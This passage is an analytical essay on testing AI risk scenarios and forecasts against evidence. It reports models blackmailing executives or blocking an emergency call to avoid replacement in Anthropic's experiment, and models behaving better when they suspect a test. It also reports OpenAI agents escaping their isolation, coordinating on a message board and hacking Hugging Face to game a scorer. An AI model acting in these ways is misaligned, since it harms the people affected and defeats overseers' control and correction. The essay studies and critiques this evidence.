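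An answer that changes can still change by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction, as it did in the argument about release dates. People can also easily explain away an unwelcome result after seeing it. Suppose a utility tests the AI from the grid story in 200 simulated emergencies, and it never touches the manual switch. If it tampered with the switch in 2% of such emergencies, the chance of seeing no tampering in 200 independent tests would be under 2%. An author who keeps the same estimate after this result should explain why. There may be a good reason, such as evidence that the AI can recognise a test, but the author should state it before the tests begin and say what result would lower the estimate. Murray and colleagues hope to do something similar by publishing predictions before experiments that compare how well people perform cyber tasks with and without AI.

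## Checking scenarios against experiments and events

When a utility runs a scenario-based test, such as putting its AI through 200 simulated emergencies, it makes up the emergencies but not the AI's responses. It can therefore get a result it didn't expect, unlike the writer of the grid story. Real events can also surprise people, and nobody designs them to prove a point.

### Anthropic's test of 16 models

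Anthropic's blackmail experiment is the best-known test of this kind. According to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, the researchers put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies, where the models could act without asking anyone. Each model had only a harmless business goal, according to the study's highlights, reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers then either threatened to replace the model with a newer version or gave the company a new direction that conflicted with the model's goal.

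Models from every developer did something harmful in at least some runs. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that the highest blackmail rate was 96%. The Decoder describes a more extreme scenario in which a model could cause a manager's death by blocking an emergency call. Most models blocked the call when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was an exception. According to the news report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, it resorted to blackmail only after the researchers adapted the scenario for it, and then 12% of the time. Adapting a scenario is a legitimate way to look for weaknesses. But if researchers can keep changing a scenario until a model misbehaves, the result shows that such a scenario exists without showing that such scenarios are common.

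Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that the researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals, and that models generally preferred ethical options when they had any. The 96% is therefore the rate at which one model used blackmail when it had no better option. To estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use, we would have to multiply that rate by the chance that such a situation arises, which the experiment did not measure. If one office task in a million combines a threatened model, a compromising secret and no honest way out, we should expect about one case of blackmail per million tasks, and if one in a thousand does, about one per thousand. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the study.

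### From behaviour to motive

Anthropic's text, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributes the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than to confusion or error. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, urge more caution about such claims. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with 1970s research on whether apes could master human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They recommend that AI researchers avoid these mistakes.

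The complaint about anecdotes doesn't apply very well to Anthropic's study, which tested many models and counted how often each behaviour occurred. The complaint about human traits is more serious, because the claim that a model wanted to survive is an interpretation of the blackmail email, not something the study observed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the company and not about their own survival. The models may also have been playing a role, or solving a problem to which the researchers had left only one solution.

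Predicting what the model will do elsewhere depends on which explanation is right. If it was continuing a familiar plot about a threatened machine and a guilty executive, it may behave well in offices without that kind of drama. If it resists replacement in general, it should also do so in less dramatic ways. Researchers could test this by removing the affair from the emails and giving the model a mundane way to avoid replacement, such as editing a settings file.

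### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic also found that models misbehaved less when they suspected a test. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when it believed the situation was real, and that Anthropic sees this as a sign of greater risk in real use.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of runs, and uses blackmail in 10% of those runs and 50% of the others. Its overall rate is 26%. If the suspicion restrains it, the rate in an equally desperate real situation would be 50%, about twice what the test found.

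However, the researchers could only sort the runs by the model's stated belief, not assign beliefs at random. Something else might make a model both treat the story as real and follow its plot, and then changing the belief alone might not change the behaviour. A model playing a character could also write that the situation is real because the character would think so. A better experiment would make a random half of the runs more realistic and compare the two halves.

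It is also hard to establish that models recognise tests by understanding their situation. A 2025 study by Needham and others reported such recognition, but Uuk and colleagues point out that the models may have seen the public test questions during training. If so, they could have remembered the questions without working out that they were being tested. Testers face a similar practical problem either way, because a model that remembers Anthropic's fictional company might behave well in that scenario but not elsewhere.

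Anthropic's conclusion that current safety training does not reliably prevent this behaviour applies fairly well to real use. A few clear failures are enough to refute the claim that the training always works, and there is no obvious reason why a model would behave better in a real office than in a fictional one. The 96% figure does not carry over to real use, because nobody knows how often real situations resemble the test. The claim about strategic motives does not carry over either, and establishing it requires experiments that rule out the other explanations. Applying any of these results to future models requires a key, as it did for scenario B.

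### Grading the evidence for loss of control

Anthropic's study is one of 19 that Uuk and colleagues assessed in a paper of October 2026. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess the risk that people lose control of AI, but nobody had systematically graded the evidence for that risk. Uuk and colleagues extracted eight properties considered relevant to loss of control in published threat models, such as strategic deception, and assessed how good the evidence is that current or near-future AI systems have each one.

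Three of the researchers independently scored every study on whether it measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They scored each criterion as reasonable, caution or insufficient, and used the majority score.

A single score of "insufficient" makes a study's evidence "speculative". If most of the scores are "caution", the study makes the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether its results count for or against the property. If most are "reasonable", the study makes it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The overall verdict on a property depends on its best studies and on whether other studies contradict them.

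Each score applies to a claim, not to a whole experiment. Anthropic's study, for example, received "reasonable" for how well it measured agency (the ability to plan and act independently) but only "caution" for how well it measured self-preservation.

The researchers also worked out how their verdicts would change under stricter or more lenient scoring.

| Property | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
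|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself without help) | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only matched the intended one in training) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it is scored) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
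| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

No study was rated "reasonable" on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Only one result was strong enough to be rated "highly", and it was evidence against the danger, because the models in that study failed tests of situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible".

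Uuk and colleagues use that phrase for evidence that points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses. They stress that it is not a probability, though it can easily be misread as "unlikely". They don't combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control itself, because nobody knows whether the eight properties together would be enough to cause it.

The grading rules are clear enough for other people to apply, but they ignore the number of weak studies. Four of the seven results on strategic deception are "weakly plausible", and the verdict would be the same if there were forty. Weak evidence can accumulate. Four independent studies with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 5. The rule is still defensible here because the studies aren't fully independent. Most prompted or strongly guided the model towards deception, so one explanation could undermine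 several of them at once.

Another problem is that Uuk and colleagues gave priority to influential studies, and striking demonstrations attract more attention than experiments in which nothing happens. They argue that this bias makes their cautious conclusion safer, since even a favourable selection produced only weak evidence. Their argument is right about the strength of the evidence, but the selection also makes it less certain that the evidence points towards the danger, because uneventful experiments may be missing.

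They also suggest that nobody may be able to responsibly gather realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties. Researchers can't let an AI try to spread across the real internet to see whether it succeeds. A regulator who waited for a verdict of "highly plausible" might therefore wait until after a disaster. But the same limit would apply if AI were harmless, so the shortage of realistic evidence supports neither side.

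The 19 studies cover systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues concluded that models can reward hack but left open whether they would do so outside artificial conditions. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence on this.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around these restrictions, exchanged messages through a shared internal system, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Agents running an unreleased research model did most of this, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products.

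Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour independently (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

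The agents' goal is less obvious. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that stealing answers was not the main motive. Each task required an agent to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Many agents had impossible tasks but had worked out the text by other means. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

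OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but its account includes the same belief about the scorer. The belief was wrong. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found the text, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

Both accounts of the motive rely heavily on what the agents wrote while reasoning. This is better evidence than their actions alone, but the warning from Summerfield and colleagues about human traits also applies. Some agents wrote about helping their "peers", which might reflect a stable tendency to cooperate or a phrase they picked up from other agents' messages. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where noted.

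The incident makes some of the assumptions in AI scenarios more credible. Anthropic deliberately left its models no honest way to succeed, but this apparently happened by accident at OpenAI, so critics have less reason to question whether it occurs outside designed experiments. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

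The agents also knew they were being tested, since they reasoned at length about how the scorer would mark them, but they still broke into a real company. Anthropic's models behaved better when they suspected a test, but OpenAI's agents show that a company can't rely on this. An important difference is that Anthropic's models may have suspected that someone was checking whether they would behave well, while OpenAI's agents were trying to get a good mark for hacking.

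The grid story stipulated that engineers failed to notice the AI's misunderstood goal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board use or understand its importance. This is one case at one company, but a critic can no longer say that a competent AI developer would never overlook such a problem.

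In the reward hacking incident, the models cheated although nobody had prompted them to. But this happened during an internal evaluation, so it doesn't show how often the models that customers use would do the same.

### Scenario B and the incident

Scenario B shares an agent, a scorer and a flawed barrier with the event, but it did not predict them, because it was written after OpenAI and the investigators published their reports in August 2026. Anyone who has read about an event can write a scenario that resembles it, whether or not the scenario gets the causes right. The resemblance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that scenario B gets the causes right.

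The incident can still support the mechanism in scenario B, where an agent has more reason to cross the barrier when honest work earns it less. If honest work earns nothing and a failed attempt carries no penalty, the expected score from trying is 100p, so any chance of success gives the agent a motive. Agents with impossible tasks were in roughly that position, and their tasks dominated the message board. The 93% figure would be impressive if someone had predicted this pattern in June, but without that prediction it is a good reason to run an experiment.

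Other facts fit scenario B badly. Its agent cares only about its own score, but Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The real agents also acted on a false belief about the scorer, so the relevant chance of success is the one an agent expects, not the true one. The author could add cooperation and false beliefs to scenario B, but would be revising it after the event to fit the facts.

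Before the incident, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It added that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation. The report deserves more credit than scenario B, because METR couldn't copy an event that hadn't happened. But "plausibly" doesn't commit METR to a probability. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee and one of the investigators, still found the incident surprising, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

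Vague scenarios are even easier to match to events. A scenario in which "an AI does something its makers did not intend" will match some event almost every year, whether AI is dangerous or merely unreliable.

### The first grades for *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors took a bigger risk by putting dates and figures in *AI 2027*. In February 2026 they compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each quantitative result as a pace relative to the scenario, so 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

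The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

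Some grades depend on choices the graders had to make. METR's time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research scored badly, largely because the group has since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the group suggested that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

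The result also depends on the method of averaging. The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers categories because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it considers less central. This reason is sensible, and the group's choice lowered its own grade. But a choice that can move the result from 65% to 84% should be made before anyone knows the results.

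The group graded its own predictions and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace. It admitted that some were easy, since parts of the story were already true when it came out. It also admitted that *AI 2027* had overstated OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which the story put at three to nine months. The group now estimates that the real lead is zero to two months. This error matters much more to the story's endings than a disappointing software score does, because the dispute between Kokotajlo and Buterin depended on how far behind the other companies would be.

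In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), after removing older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores. Concentrating on recent predictions is reasonable, but some of the improvement may come from leaving out a bad result. The group does report new misses. For example, China has not brought its AI projects together as the story said it would by mid-2026, and the survey the group used to measure public concern about AI showed no progress.

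Outsiders have also checked *AI 2027* against events. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) found that AI agents were behind. A later post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, but it judged one of them by a newer version of the test that *AI 2027* had named. Its author considers the two versions interchangeable. That may be true, but leaving the decision to the grader can change the verdict.

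A fairer test is to compare *AI 2027* with forecasts people made without a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written jointly with the AI Futures Project and another group, analyses a survey that allows a rough comparison. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey's respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* therefore seems to have done no better on software and considerably better on revenue, although the two sets of questions don't match exactly.

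None of these results tests the most alarming part of the story, in which Agent-4 may be working against its makers. A reader of the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that people can grade claims about test scores and revenue, but can't grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Accurate revenue predictions are a reason to trust the authors' other predictions about revenue, but not their account of Agent-4.

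The group also uses the grades to adjust its forecast. If events are "roughly on track", it keeps the story's sequence of events and changes the timing. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, before the group allows for slower growth in computing power and staff. But measuring the pace doesn't test whether the world is following that sequence. The group considers whether events are heading in a different direction, but it relies on judgement and has published no rule for deciding.

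### What a fair record would need

Kokotajlo became known for an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that someone who didn't check the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the following years. That is impressive, but people remember the scenario because it did well. If a hundred people write scenarios and each has a 5% chance of matching events by luck, about five will match, and people will quote those five. To judge Kokotajlo's success properly, we would need a list of comparable scenarios from 2021, including forgotten ones. His second scenario, *AI 2027*, is a better test of his skill because people were watching it before they knew how it would turn out.

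A fair record therefore has to include every scenario from the start, with its date and original wording. The wording also has to be precise. One reader of the *AI 2027* grades complained that the story had companies updating their models "frequently" without specifying how often. Even a forecast that looks precise can be hard to grade. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster decided in the summer that this had already proved wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than expected.

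The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Each prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and nobody edits the wording afterwards. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The record is unusually open, though self-graded. But the 48% hit rate isn't enough to judge the predictions by, because it would be excellent if each had looked 10% likely beforehand and poor if each had looked 90% likely.

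Forecasters solve this problem by giving odds, which they can then score. One common method, the *Brier score*, takes the stated probability p and gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A forecaster who states 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 or 0.64. The rule rewards honesty. If someone's real belief is q, the expected penalty for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

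which is smallest when p equals q. A person who believes 80% and states 80% can expect a penalty of 0.16. If the same person exaggerates and states 100%, the expected penalty rises to 0.20.

The forecaster should not be the only one to write the questions or judge the answers, because someone who chooses the questions can avoid errors by asking only about familiar subjects. In December 2024, a writer at Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025 in a survey that another group designed and later scored. The writer's predictions were too high for AI test scores and far too low for AI revenue.

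Forecasters also need to say in advance what would change their minds. A scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum does this for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. The grader, who is not Aschenbrenner, states what would reverse each verdict and leaves the AGI prediction open because its deadline has not passed. The grader also does not count two predictions as successes, despite favourable headlines.

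A record of this kind can include predictions about the steps that are supposed to lead to human extinction, but not about extinction itself, since nobody would be left to score them. Scenario B, for instance, could be used to predict that agents with impossible tasks will try to cross the barrier less than half as often if they can report that a task is impossible and still earn partial credit. Whoever makes the prediction would specify the test, the number of runs and a deadline, and someone else would run the test.

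Suppose the author and a critic agree beforehand that this result has an 80% chance of occurring if scenario B describes the agents' motive correctly, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If the result occurs, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, and a reader who gave that description a 10% probability of being correct should raise it to about 23%. If the result doesn't occur, the reader should lower it to about 3%.
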